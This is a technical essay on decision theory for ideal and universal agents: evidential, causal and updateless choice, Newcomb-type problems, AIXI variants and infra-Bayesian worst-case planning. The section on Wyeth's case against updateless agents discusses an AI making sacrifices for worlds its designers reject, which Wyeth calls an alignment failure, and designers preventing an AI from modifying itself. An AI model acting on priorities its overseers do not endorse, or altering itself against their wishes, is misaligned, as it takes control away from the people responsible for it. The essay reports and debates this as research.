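A visit to the doctor is worth $-4$. The action-evidential agent goes and the policy-evidential agent doesn't. The causal agent also goes, because staying away and petting any kitten it meets is worth $-4.4$. According to Everitt and colleagues, the policy-evidential agent stays away because it would not pet a kitten and takes this as a sign that it is healthy.

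The arithmetic only partly supports this explanation. An agent that falls ill at once must still take a second action, which has no effect. The model gives this planned idle action a probability of one half, which halves the weight of the histories in which the agent falls ill. If the planned idle action were almost certain, the probability of falling ill at once would be about 20/41. Staying away would then be worth about $-5.1$, and the policy-evidential agent would also see the doctor. The two agents disagree only if the idle action's probability is below about 0.62.

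The rule conditions on the actions that occur in a history, and an infected agent usually meets no kitten, so it has no chance to leave one alone. An agent that could condition directly on its disposition not to pet kittens would put its chance of infection at 0.2 and value staying away at $-2$. The formula therefore provides weaker evidence than "the kind of agent I am", which is how the paper describes the evidence this rule uses.

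### Which rule wins

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | both boxes |
| With a contract | refuse, one box | refuse, one box | sign, one box |
| With looking | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | doctor, don't pet | no doctor, don't pet | doctor, pet |

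Everitt and colleagues think a decision rule should be judged by whether its agents win, meaning they get the most utility. They consider taking one box and petting the kitten the winning choices. Since the causal rule fails in the Newcomb problems and the evidential rules fail in the kitten problem, they conclude that neither theory is the final answer. In Newcomb with Looking, they think the winning agent would be indifferent to looking and take one box, which none of the three rules recommends.

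This verdict uses a different test for each problem. The test for Newcomb's problem compares the average results of agents that choose differently, and those that take one box end up richer. By that test, agents that leave the kitten alone also do better, averaging $-2$ against $-7$ for those that pet it. The test for the kitten problem holds fixed whether the agent is infected and measures what petting adds. By that test, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem wins by \$1,000.

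One can reasonably defend using both tests. If everybody switched to taking one box, a good predictor would fill more boxes, but if everybody started petting kittens, half of them would still be infected. However, the model $\mu$ doesn't represent this difference. If the prize in the opaque box is \$10,000 instead of a million, and the predictor is right 80% of the time, Newcomb's problem has exactly the same probabilities and causal arrows as the kitten problem, and every payoff is \$10,000 higher. A rule that uses only this information must either take one box and leave the kitten alone, or take both boxes and pet it. To win in both problems, an agent has to know why the hidden state and its action are linked.

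Everitt and colleagues make a related point about an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own source code. Their causal graphs leave out the logical link that makes the opponent defect exactly when the agent does.

### If the agent knows its own inclinations

Defenders of evidential decision theory argue that their theory allows the agent to pet the kitten in the kitten problem. Arbital's *Toxoplasmosis dilemma* summarizes their argument that noticing an impulse to pet the kitten is already bad news, and that petting it is no further bad news.

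Suppose that 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones feel an urge to pet the kitten, and that the parasite affects petting only through this urge. An agent that notices the urge puts its chance of infection at 0.8 whether or not it pets the kitten. Petting is then worth $-7$ and not petting $-8$. Without the urge, the chance is 0.2, so petting is worth $-1$ and not petting $-2$. The evidential agent therefore pets the kitten in both cases.

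Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the name with a player who feels a tickle in one finger exactly when the million is in the box. Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a signal of this kind, because a common cause can influence its choice only through its beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the argument in a few lines. Let $C$ be the common cause, $A$ the act, $S$ the state and $T$ a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells's assumption is that

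$$P(A \mid T, C) = P(A \mid T, \text{not } C)$$

Since independence is symmetric, the act is no evidence about the cause once the agent knows $T$. It is therefore no evidence about the state either, so $P(S \mid A, T) = P(S \mid T)$. In the terms of Proposition 10, if the history $h$ includes the agent's knowledge of its inclinations, then $\mu(s \mid ha) = \mu(s \mid h)$, and the action-evidential and causal rules coincide.

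In the paper's version of the kitten problem, the parasite changes only the model's probabilities for the agent's actions. This gives the agent nothing to notice, so the defence needs an extra percept before the choice. The essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* deliberately rules out such a signal. It describes agents with one module that models the world and another that calculates the best action. The first module has no access to the agent's utility function or the second module's workings, so the agent never learns its own inclinations. In a LessWrong page also titled *toxoplasmosis dilemma*, the parasite makes its host enjoy petting more. The page calls perfect self-knowledge an unrealistic assumption for humans.

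An evidential agent needs to know about its urge to pet kittens, because being able to predict its own behaviour is not enough. If evidential agents hardly ever pet kittens, not petting gives such an agent almost no evidence about its health, but as Arbital notes, petting would still be bad news.

There is also a problem with how the agent gets this knowledge. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, thought that deliberation supplies it, so that by the end the act provides no further information. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled this as a gradual process. Let $p$ be the agent's current probability of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent shifts probability towards whichever act currently looks better, and the act becomes less informative as the agent becomes surer of its choice. For example, suppose a full box is more probable given one-boxing than given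 two-boxing, by a gap of $4p(1-p)$. Taking one box looks better while this gap is above 0.001. An agent that starts undecided, at $p = 0.5$, therefore moves towards taking one box until $p$ is about 0.00025, where the two acts look equally good. The defence says the agent should end up taking both boxes, but it never does. Huttegger avoids this result by dropping the assumption that the gap closes only as the agent becomes certain of its choice.

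Khan shows that Huttegger's repair works for Newcomb's problem but not in general. In Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a small cost. Death, who predicts travellers well, will be waiting in the city where he expects the traveller to be. A simple evidential agent stays, because fleeing has a cost and Death will probably find it in either city. A causal agent wants to switch as soon as it leans towards either choice. If it deliberates until neither act looks better, it flees with a probability a little below one half. Khan finds that the evidential agent's final choice depends on exactly how its self-knowledge grows during deliberation.

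Where the tickle defence succeeds, it also makes the evidential agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because an agent that already knows its inclination learns nothing more about what is in the opaque box from choosing. The agent then does well in the kitten problem but misses out on the million in Newcomb's problem, as the similarity between the two problems would suggest.

### Where the modeller puts the uncertainty

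The causal rule has a difficulty of its own, which is that its advice depends on what the modeller calls a hidden state. Any model $\mu$ can be rewritten with a single hidden state $s_0$:

$$\mu'(s_0, h) = \sum_s \mu(s, h)$$

In the rewritten kitten problem, the agent falls ill by chance instead of from a hidden parasite. The probability of illness is 0.8 after petting the kitten and 0.2 after not petting it. Every history has the same probability as before, so both evidential agents choose as before. But the causal agent no longer has an uncertain hidden state to hold fixed. It values petting the kitten at $-7$ and not petting it at $-2$, so it does not pet it. The same rewriting makes the causal agent take one box in Newcomb's problem.

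The agent cannot learn which model is right from any record of actions and percepts, because both models give every record the same probability. The modeller has to know from some other source which facts are already settled when the agent acts. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to decide this in general.

The problem is worse for a universal agent, which has no modeller to specify the hidden state. If its hypotheses are universes, the natural hidden state is which universe it lives in. In the example of the unconnected button and lamp, if the agent's list of hypotheses contains universes A and B separately, the causal rule leaves each at one half and gives light a probability of 0.5 after a press. If the list contains only the mixture of A and B, as a single universe, the rule gives 0.82, even though both lists describe the same distribution over histories.

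### The rules in universal agents

Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI by applying the simplicity prior to actions and percepts together. Joint AIXI follows the action-evidential rule. Just before predicting a percept, it updates the weights of its universes on the next action but not on later planned actions, which is why Wyeth and Hutter call the rule somewhat short-sighted. In Newcomb with Looking, such an agent with the paper's model would assign looking a value of \$501,000, although it would take both boxes afterwards. Hutter's 2005 book contains another mixture that can be read as an attempt to update on intended actions in advance, but Wyeth and Hutter report that it does not meet the conditions for an environment.

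Meulemans and colleagues use the action-evidential rule for any list of universes whose mixture has a grain of uncertainty. They replace the self-model in the mixture $\rho$ with a policy $\pi$ of the agent's choice and keep the predictions for percepts:

$$\rho^\pi(h_{<t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\;\rho(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

An embedded best response is a policy that has the highest value under $\rho^\pi$ from every history onwards. Joint AIXI follows such a policy, using the simplicity prior. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the action-evidential rule to the causal one because it opens ways for similar agents to cooperate and because it fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. They set the policy-evidential rule aside because it is hard to formalise in their setting and remote from those models. Fitting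 current models is convenient, but it does not show that the action-evidential rule gives better decisions. An agent using that rule would still refuse to pet the kitten if petting were correlated with illness in its universes.

In the other mixture that Wyeth and Hutter consider, which converts each universe $\lambda$ to an environment before mixing, actions never change the weights:

$$w(\lambda \mid e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\lambda)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\lambda(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

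Meulemans and colleagues also describe causal decision theory as updating on percepts only. This is stricter than the causal rule of Everitt and colleagues, which treats an action as evidence once the agent has taken it, but not while the agent is considering it.

The difference appears once an agent plans two steps ahead. Suppose the agent in the lamp example plays two rounds and uses the rule of Everitt and colleagues. It gives light in the first round a probability of 0.5 whatever it does. But it foresees that by the second round it will count its first press as evidence for universe A, so it expects light in the second round with probability 0.70 if it presses in the first and 0.30 if it doesn't. It would therefore give up as much as 0.39 for a press that does nothing. An agent that updates only on percepts gives light a probability of 0.5 in every case and would give up nothing for the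 press. But it never learns from its own past behaviour, even when that behaviour is informative.

This mixture still gives some weight to evidential reasoning because its hypotheses include joint AIXI's way of predicting percepts as well as AIXI's. For example, an evidential predictor might assign probability 0.82 to the lamp lighting after a press, and a causal one 0.5. If the two start with equal weight and the agent presses, the evidential predictor's weight rises to 0.62 if the lamp lights and falls to 0.26 if it stays dark. The agent can therefore learn from experience whether its actions are evidence about things they don't cause. But it learns this only for the actions it takes, and for the others it still relies on the prior.

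## Choosing a policy before seeing any evidence

Under all the rules so far, the agent revises its beliefs after each percept and then chooses its next action. In updateless choice, the agent instead compares whole policies once, by their value under its prior, and follows the best one whatever it observes. This resembles applying the policy-evidential rule only once, before the first percept.

### Counterfactual mugging

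Vladimir Nesov gave the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for \$100. On heads, it pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails, and Omega will never come back.

| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Value under the prior |
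|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that chooses by the last column pays. If the agent instead updates on the toss, only the tails column still matters to it, so it refuses under the two evidential rules and the causal rule.

Nesov points out that an agent who knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract that fined it \$1,000 for refusing. Here the agent never gets the chance to sign one, but an updateless agent doesn't need to, because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to.

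The two ways of choosing often agree. The value of a policy $\pi$ under the prior is a sum over possible worlds $w$:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_w P(w)\,U(w,\pi)$$

Suppose the agent's action after history $h$ affects its utility only in worlds where $h$ occurs. Then only those worlds matter for choosing the action, and their part of the sum equals $P(h)$ times the expected utility given $h$. Dividing by $P(h)$ gives the value an updating agent would use, without changing which action is best. This condition fails in counterfactual mugging, because the agent's response to tails determines what it gets on heads.

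AIXI's environments always meet the condition, since a percept can depend only on actions the agent has taken. Wyeth and Hutter note that a policy that is optimal for AIXI at the start therefore stays optimal later, except after histories that had probability zero. Choosing in advance makes a difference only if the agent has hypotheses in which its policy affects the outcome other than through the actions it takes. A coupled prior over universes can express the game by pairing policies that pay with worlds where Omega is generous. But an agent that conditions on its history as it goes still refuses to pay after seeing tails.

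One argument for paying uses a symmetric version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for \$100, then pays \$10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gets \$9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing. This is a strong argument against refusing, but not quite an argument for updateless choice, because an evidential agent might also pay if it took its payment on heads as a sign that it would have paid on tails. Ordinary bets have a similar structure. Someone who loses an unenforceable bet and pays anyway gives up money that would have come back to them only if the bet had gone the other way.

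An early objection involves a second predictor, No-mega, who gives \$10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise, being a payer is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and being a refuser is worth $10{,}000p$. Paying is better only if $p$ is below about 33%. An updateless agent has to use the value of $p$ from before it met either predictor, even after it meets Omega.

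### Wei Dai's proposal

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed a general theory under which an agent pays Omega, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai treats the agent as a program $S$ that receives an input $X$, containing all its memories and observations, and must return an output $Y$. The agent compares possible outputs by considering what would follow if $S$ returned each one on input $X$. Any program that calls $S$ on $X$, or calls another subroutine on $X$ that always gives the same results as $S$, would then receive the same output. The comparison therefore takes copies and accurate simulations of the agent into account.

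The agent has a list of world programs $P_1, P_2, \ldots$, which are the worlds it cares about, and a utility function over how all of them run. For each possible output $Y$, a part that Dai calls the mathematical intuition gives probabilities $P_Y$ for the runs $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ of those programs. The agent returns

$$Y^* = \arg\max_Y \sum_{E_1,E_2,\ldots} P_Y(E_1,E_2,\ldots)\;U(E_1,E_2,\ldots)$$

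Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short world program that gives the agent \$100 to start with and runs once for each side of the coin. Paying leaves the agent with nothing in one run and \$10,100 in the other, for an average of \$5,050. Refusing leaves it with \$100 in both. Even if Omega predicts imperfectly, paying is better as long as it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

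The agent never removes a world program from its list or changes the program's weight. If it can see that a program's run doesn't depend on the agent's current output, it ignores that program. This is enough to reproduce ordinary learning, as another of Dai's examples shows. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. Before the first draw, the best answer is 1/2. After one red ball it is 4/9, because the agent gets this input only in worlds where the first ball is red, and its answer affects its score only in those worlds.

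Dai's first version chose an output only for the input that the agent had received. This causes trouble when answers to different inputs have to fit together. Suppose that two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, and that they win only if they press different buttons. Neither copy can tell from its own number which button to press. Dai's later version solves this by choosing a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. Before looking at its input, the agent calculates

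$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

for every mapping $f$, where $M(f,E)$ is the probability that the worlds run as $E$ if the agent implements $f$. It finds the best mapping $f^*$ and then returns $f^*(X)$. For the two buttons, one best mapping sends 1 to the left button and 2 to the right. (The mapping with the buttons swapped is just as good, so the copies must also break ties in the same way.)

Dai left two large problems open. Nobody knew how to build the mathematical intuition, which has to assess what would follow if a program returned something it may never return. Nobody knew how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, either. Dai also suggested a default list of worlds that contains every mathematical structure, because all of them may exist. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that they do, and calls them the Level IV multiverse.

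### Kosoy's measures of intelligence

Kosoy, who posted as Squark, used decision theory to define how intelligent a program is. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, Kosoy's measures score a program running on a machine that is part of the world, as in the example of the Snarks.

The first version, from 2013, starts with a rough model of the machine and its surroundings. The prior over worlds is the simplicity prior after an imagined period in which every observation agreed with the model. Let $U$ be the utility of the world's whole history and let $Q$ be the program that the machine holds at step $t$. The evidential and causal theories then give two different scores:

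$$I_{\text{EDT}}(Q) = \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{program at } t \text{ is } Q\,], \qquad I_{\text{CDT}}(Q) = \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{program at } t \text{ is } Q)\,]$$

Which program counts as the most intelligent depends on which score one uses. A program gets a higher evidential score for being common in good worlds, even if it does nothing to make them good, like the button in the lamp example.

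The causal score does not count this, because its intervention changes the program at step $t$ and leaves everything earlier, including any prediction, as it was. The program with the highest causal score will therefore take both boxes if the predictor filled them before step $t$.

Kosoy's updateless version relies on limits to computing time. A program for the physics of a world, together with all the random numbers it uses, determines the world's whole history, including which program $Q$ the machine holds. A reasoner with unlimited time could work out both $Q$ and the utility $U$, so being told $Q$ would add nothing. A reasoner with almost no time couldn't use the information. Learning $Q$ raises the estimate of $U$ the most at some running time in between, when the reasoner can see what would follow from $Q$ but can't yet work out that the world contains it. Kosoy uses this running time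 to define a maximally intelligent program, which is the best program for the kind of world that gives rise to it. A program either meets this definition or doesn't, and Kosoy saw no sensible way to turn it into a score for comparing programs.

*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014) does give an updateless score. Kosoy starts from an innate model $N$ of the agent's hardware. For example, $N$ might describe a universal Turing machine whose sensory registers can take any value. A hypothesis $H$ about the world gets the weight

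$$2^{-\ell(H)}\,\big(1 - e^{-t(H)/\tau}\big)$$

where $\ell(H)$ is its length in bits, $t(H)$ is the time for which it agrees with $N$, and $\tau$ is roughly how long the designer expects $N$ to hold. A hypothesis that always agrees with $N$ keeps its full simplicity weight. One that departs from $N$ at time $\tau$ keeps 63% of it, and one that departs at $\tau/100$ keeps 1%.

A program's score is its expected utility over these hypotheses, assuming that the world contains that program. Under most hypotheses this assumption is false, so computing the score requires a way to reason from a false mathematical statement. Kosoy gives every statement a probability of one half and then conditions on finding no contradiction of length up to $D$. One can then assume a false statement and ask what follows, as long as every refutation of it is longer than $D$. In simple cases this gives the right answer,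 whereas an agent that relied on proofs might take the \$5 bill. It works because the proof that an action pays a certain amount is short, while a proof of which action the agent takes is long.

Kosoy interprets the score as the value of an answer to the question "what should I program into my robot?" The designer answers before the robot has seen anything, so the best program pays in counterfactual mugging, other things being equal. But Kosoy called the framework only partly updateless, because the weights already favour worlds where the hardware works as $N$ describes. The framework fails if the robot doesn't exist in the world where the coin landed heads, because the designer has defined the robot's utility in terms of $N$, which assumes that the robot exists.

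A second version, from March 2014, drops this update. Kosoy had found that the right value of $\tau$ was hard to determine and that any such update went against the idea of updateless choice. The update also made the agent fragile. If it discovered even a small early violation of $N$, it would have no grounds for trusting its own mind. For example, $N$ might describe a human brain down to its elementary particles. A person with this model would lose those grounds on discovering that they are a simulation detailed only down to molecules.

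The new measure uses two worlds. In an ideal world $X$, the hardware always works as $N$ describes. The physical world $Y$ has no such restriction, and all the utility is there. The score of a program $q$ is

$$I_U(q) = \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\,\mathbb{E}_L[\,U(Y_D) \mid Q(X_T) = q\,]\,\big]\;\Big|\;N\,\Big]$$

$D$ is a program for the physical world, drawn from the plain simplicity prior. $T$ is a program for the ideal world, including whatever process writes $q$ there, and Kosoy admits only versions of $T$ that agree with $N$. The innermost average, over $L$, covers logical uncertainty and estimates how good the physical world would be if the process in the ideal world wrote $q$. The two worlds are linked, though no signal passes between them, because $T$ can be a good model of how real, imperfect machines come to be programmed. What is written in the ideal world therefore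 gives information about what those machines run.

This version can handle a world in which the robot doesn't exist, but it needs a utility function that covers every possible world. Kosoy's example is an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life. The designer fixes a way to decode any sequence of numbers into a grid of cells. The agent counts gliders where the cells obey the game's rules and treats the other cells separately, for example by giving them no value.

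### What a fixed prior costs

When a false hypothesis predicts badly, an updating agent gives it less weight, so it has less influence on the agent's choices. An updateless agent can calculate the same predictions, and the convergence theorem still holds for them. But false hypotheses can keep influencing its choices, because it still gives every world in its prior the original weight, including worlds it knows it isn't in.

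*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* illustrates the problem with a lizard world, where lizards reward the agent for how it behaves in other worlds. Suppose that in the actual world policy A is worth 0.51 and policy B is worth 0.50. A lizard world with a prior weight of 0.02 is worth 1 if the agent follows B in the actual world, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$V(A) = 0.98 \times 0.51 \approx 0.50, \qquad V(B) = 0.98 \times 0.50 + 0.02 \times 1 = 0.51$$

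The agent follows B forever, even if its first percept proves that it isn't in the lizard world. An updating agent would switch to A as soon as it saw that percept. The problem could be much worse under a simplicity prior, because a lizard world may have a shorter description than the agent's own world, and would then always have more weight. The lizard world's description must specify which behaviour the lizards reward. It needn't single out the agent's world if the lizards reward that behaviour in every world, though with bounded utility each world's behaviour may then matter less to the total utility.

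A commenter on the essay objected that updating agents have the same problem. If such an agent starts out fairly confident that a god will reward it after death for not eating apples, it will avoid apples all its life. The essay's author agreed, but thought that an updateless agent also has the lizard problem and has fewer ways to deal with it. This seems right, because the apple hypothesis fits everything the agent sees, whereas the lizard world still influences an updateless agent after the evidence has refuted it. Another commenter expected lizard worlds to be balanced by worlds that reward the opposite behaviour. The author admitted overstating the danger, but doubted that everything would cancel.

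The same problem affects agents that are supposed to learn what is valuable. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to a world where rainbows are valuable and a world where puppies are, and will find out which one it is in. It can produce 100 units of value by making rainbows in the first world, or 90 by making puppies in the second. In the essay, "nosy neighbors" are hypotheses whose values also apply to what happens in other worlds. The table gives the average value of each policy when each hypothesis's values apply only to its own world, and when they apply equally to both.

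| Policy | Own world only | Both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the first case the updateless agent follows the evidence, as its designers hoped. In the second it makes rainbows whatever it learns, because rainbows are easier to make. Some commenters couldn't see how a nosy hypothesis would make sense. The essay's author replied that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to exclude without learning.

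A fixed prior can also make a single lost coin toss very expensive. If Omega comes back every day for 50 years to collect another \$100 on the same toss, and would have paid \$10,000 a day on heads, the agent pays \$1,825,000 in all. One commenter was happy with this deal. Another would pay if a coin decided the outcome, but never if a digit of $\pi$ did, because a world with a different digit may not be possible.

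One proposed repair has the agent make an updateless choice at step $t$ from the beliefs it held at an earlier step $f(t)$, where $f(t)$ grows without limit. With $f(t) = t/2$, an agent at step 100 accepts what it learned in the first 50 steps and remains updateless about the rest. It pays Omega for a toss it learned about at step 90, but not for one it learned about at step 40. Lizard worlds that conflict with the evidence eventually lose their influence, and Omega can't collect on the same toss forever. However, the designer has to choose the delay, and an agent with a short delay will fail against predictors that an agent with a longer one would satisfy.

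### Wyeth's case against building updateless agents

Wyeth's *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, posted in July 2025, treats the drawbacks of a fixed prior as a reason not to build UDT agents. Wyeth accepts that a capable agent would want to become updateless about future choices. In Wyeth's example, Omega offers the agent \$10 if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays \$1,000, but only if the agent would have turned down the \$10. Before the toss, turning down the \$10 has an expected value of \$500 and taking it has an expected value of \$5, so the agent would want to change itself into one that turns it down. But Wyeth sees no strong reason for an agent to undo updates it has already made.

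An agent that is updateless from the moment it starts running makes sacrifices for worlds that its designers already know are not theirs. Wyeth calls these sacrifices an acausal tax. He considers such an agent malign in much the same sense that the simplicity prior is malign. The tax would probably make the agent less capable than rivals that care only about this world. If the agent outcompeted them anyway because its prior happened to be lucky, Wyeth would count that as a failure of alignment, because people would be making sacrifices for worlds they don't believe in. More evidence wouldn't help, since the agent's prior "never washes out". The tax would be harmless only if the agent's prior nearly matched its designers' beliefs, and Wyeth doubts that there is one objectively correct prior they could agree on.

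Wyeth wants agents to keep updating at least until they know as much as their designers. Designers could prevent agents from modifying themselves before they reach roughly human intelligence, or design them not to want to, for example by making them trust only their designers to change their code. Wyeth recommends that people who find updateless choice attractive start from what they believe now. They would then honour deals about coins they hadn't yet seen land when they started, but owe nothing for earlier ones.

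The usual reply is that if every capable agent would make itself updateless, designers might as well build it that way. This assumes that an updateless agent would choose to stay that way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results to this effect for several versions of updateless decision theory, but they depend on assumptions about the environment. A commenter on the essay about lizard worlds doubts one of these assumptions. A programmer's decision about what a machine should do is probably correlated with the decisions of other people, while the machine's decision a thousand years later is more likely to be correlated with those of other machines. So an agent might not want its later self to act on correlations that it doesn't share. The essay's author thinks that a theory can reasonably exclude such correlations by assuming that the environment responds only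 to an agent's policy and not to how the agent computes it.

Whether the tax is wasted also depends on whether the other worlds exist. In an online exchange, a defender of the multiverse argued that a program that runs every possible program is very short, so under the simplicity prior a multiverse of all computable worlds may be simpler than any one world in it. A sceptic answered that one also has to specify where in the multiverse we are, which adds back the length saved, and that judging the multiverse by the length of its program is circular. The sceptic still gave the multiverse a probability of about 33%, but expected a superintelligence to see that taking it seriously was a mistake. The defender asked how it could, since no observation seems able to count against the multiverse. If the probability is near 33%, it isn't obvious that an agent should ignore the other worlds.

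### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, weakens what the agent has to assume. A hypothesis is now a set $C$ of probability distributions. For instance, it might say that every second bit is zero and leave the other bits completely open. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected utility over the set. If it has several hypotheses $C_i$ with weights $w_i$, it chooses

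$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_i w_i \min_{p \in C_i} \mathbb{E}^\pi_p[U]$$

AIXI's guarantees hold only if the true environment is on its list of hypotheses. Here the true environment only has to belong to one of the sets of environments, so the agent can learn a partial description of a world too complex for it to describe fully.

These sets can also represent predictors. In Newcomb's problem, let the set contain one environment for each possible prediction, with the box filled to match. If the agent acts against the prediction, the hypothesis treats the result as infinitely good. Since the agent looks only at the worst case, this simply removes false predictions from consideration:

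| Choice | If Omega predicted one box | If Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | impossible | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | impossible | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box. In counterfactual mugging, an agent whose policy is to pay has an even chance of proving the prediction that it would refuse wrong, because it pays when the coin lands tails. Only the correct prediction remains, so paying is worth \$4,950 and refusing is worth nothing. The agent pays because it evaluates its whole policy before seeing how the coin lands.

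The method fails when the agent would never get the chance to refute a false prediction. Suppose that the box is transparent and that Omega fills it only if it predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing it full. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, the box is empty, and the agent never faces a full box. The worst case is then \$1,000 even for an agent that would take only the full box, so the agent has no reason to adopt that policy. The method works if Omega occasionally fills the box by mistake, because the agent then sometimes sees it full and can refute the prediction. The method also works if Omega instead predicts what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. Kosoy calls the required condition pseudocausality. It is weaker than the condition causal decision theory needs to do well, but somewhat stronger than some supporters of updateless choice would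 like.

Kosoy's claims mainly concern repeated problems. Almost any reasonable learning algorithm, including AIXI, learns to take one box in the repeated Newcomb's problem. Ordinary learners fail in repeated counterfactual mugging because each payment looks like a pure loss. According to Kosoy, infra-Bayesian agents converge to the best policy's payoff in both problems.

The guarantee takes the form of a regret bound. Let $V(C)$ be the highest average reward per round that an agent could guarantee itself if it knew that $C$ was the right set. Its regret after $n$ rounds is

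$$n\,V(C) - \mathbb{E}[r_1 + \cdots + r_n]$$

Appel and Kosoy published bounds on this kind of regret in 2025. If regret grows more slowly than $n$, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. The agent then does at least about as well as someone who knew $C$ from the start and played safe. That result may be much worse than the best possible one in the actual environment, especially if $C$ is large. The guarantee is also impossible in general if one mistake can do permanent harm, which Kosoy regards as the normal situation in real life.

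A critic asked why Kosoy studies repeated games, when the appeal of updateless theories is that they also give good results in a single round. Kosoy answered that a decision theory should explain how an agent could learn the model it uses, and that repetition is the simplest source of evidence. An agent might also learn from thought experiments before it faces a real problem that occurs only once. But Kosoy had only vague ideas about how an agent could learn to read other agents' source code and then deal with each one just once.

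Infra-Bayesian physicalism goes further and removes the boundary between agent and world. Its hypotheses describe the physical world together with the results of computations, and an operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the world is running. The agent's own program is one of these computations. As in Dai's theory, the agent considers what would follow if its program gave a certain output. Kosoy says this version needs a weaker fairness condition than pseudocausality, but that nobody has yet worked out how well such an agent learns. The theory also restricts what the agent can want, because its utility function can't count the running of a computation as bad in itself.

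### Imprecise probability inside AIXI

AIXI already has something in common with these worst-case planners. If the missing probability in a defective hypothesis $\nu$ means ignorance and not death, $\nu$ stands for a whole set of distributions. The set, called the core of $\nu$, contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability that $\nu$ gives it. Wyeth and Hutter then value a policy by a Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to one. For these hypotheses it equals the worst case over the core:

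$$V^\pi_\nu = \min_{p \in \mathrm{core}(\nu^\pi)} \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_t \gamma_t r_t\Big]$$

The worst continuation gives the smallest possible reward at every step. If that reward is zero, the value under the worst continuation equals AIXI's usual value. Standard AIXI therefore behaves as if it did not know what happens after a hypothesis stops producing output and assumed the worst.

The two interpretations come apart when zero isn't a possible reward. In the earlier example, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but ends the interaction half the time. The values below assume that the agent always repeats the same action:

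| Possible rewards | Missing probability means | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | death | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| −1 and 0 | death | −1 | 0 |
| −1 and 0 | ignorance | −1 | −2/3 |

When the missing probability represents ignorance, the agent expects at least the smallest reward after the interaction breaks off, so it chooses action 2 in both cases. Subtracting 2 from every reward no longer changes its decision, whereas it did when the missing probability represented death.

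The ignorance interpretation also makes values easier to approximate. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, another program can approximate the best achievable value from below. With negative rewards, the death interpretation doesn't allow this in general.

AIXI's imprecision comes only from hypotheses that can stop producing output, so that their probabilities add up to less than one. A hypothesis whose probabilities add up to one represents a single distribution, so this kind of imprecision doesn't help AIXI with predictors. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. They suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead.

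## Including the agent itself among its hypotheses

An agent needs a grain of truth to be sure that its predictions will become accurate, regardless of how it makes its choices. For an agent that models universes, this means its hypotheses must include a universe in which an agent with the same hypotheses chooses the actions. Ordinary universal priors contain no such universe, but a prior over programs with a special kind of oracle does.

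### What the agent learns if its universe is on the list

Let $\upsilon = \mu^\pi$ be the true universe, which combines the agent's real policy $\pi$ with its real environment $\mu$. Theorem 3.11 of Meulemans and colleagues states that if the agent's mixture $\rho$ dominates $\upsilon$, then with probability one

$$D(\rho,\upsilon \mid h_{<t}) \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad D(\rho,\upsilon \mid h_{<t}a_t) \to 0$$

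Here $D$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $\rho$ and $\upsilon$ give to any event in the rest of the history. The second limit covers the moment after the agent has acted and before the percept arrives. The proof applies Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to universes instead of environments.

The conclusion covers the agent's own actions as well as its percepts, and also other agents that are forming beliefs about it. The agent doesn't have to work out what they think it thinks, and so on without end, because its mixture converges on the outcome of that reasoning.

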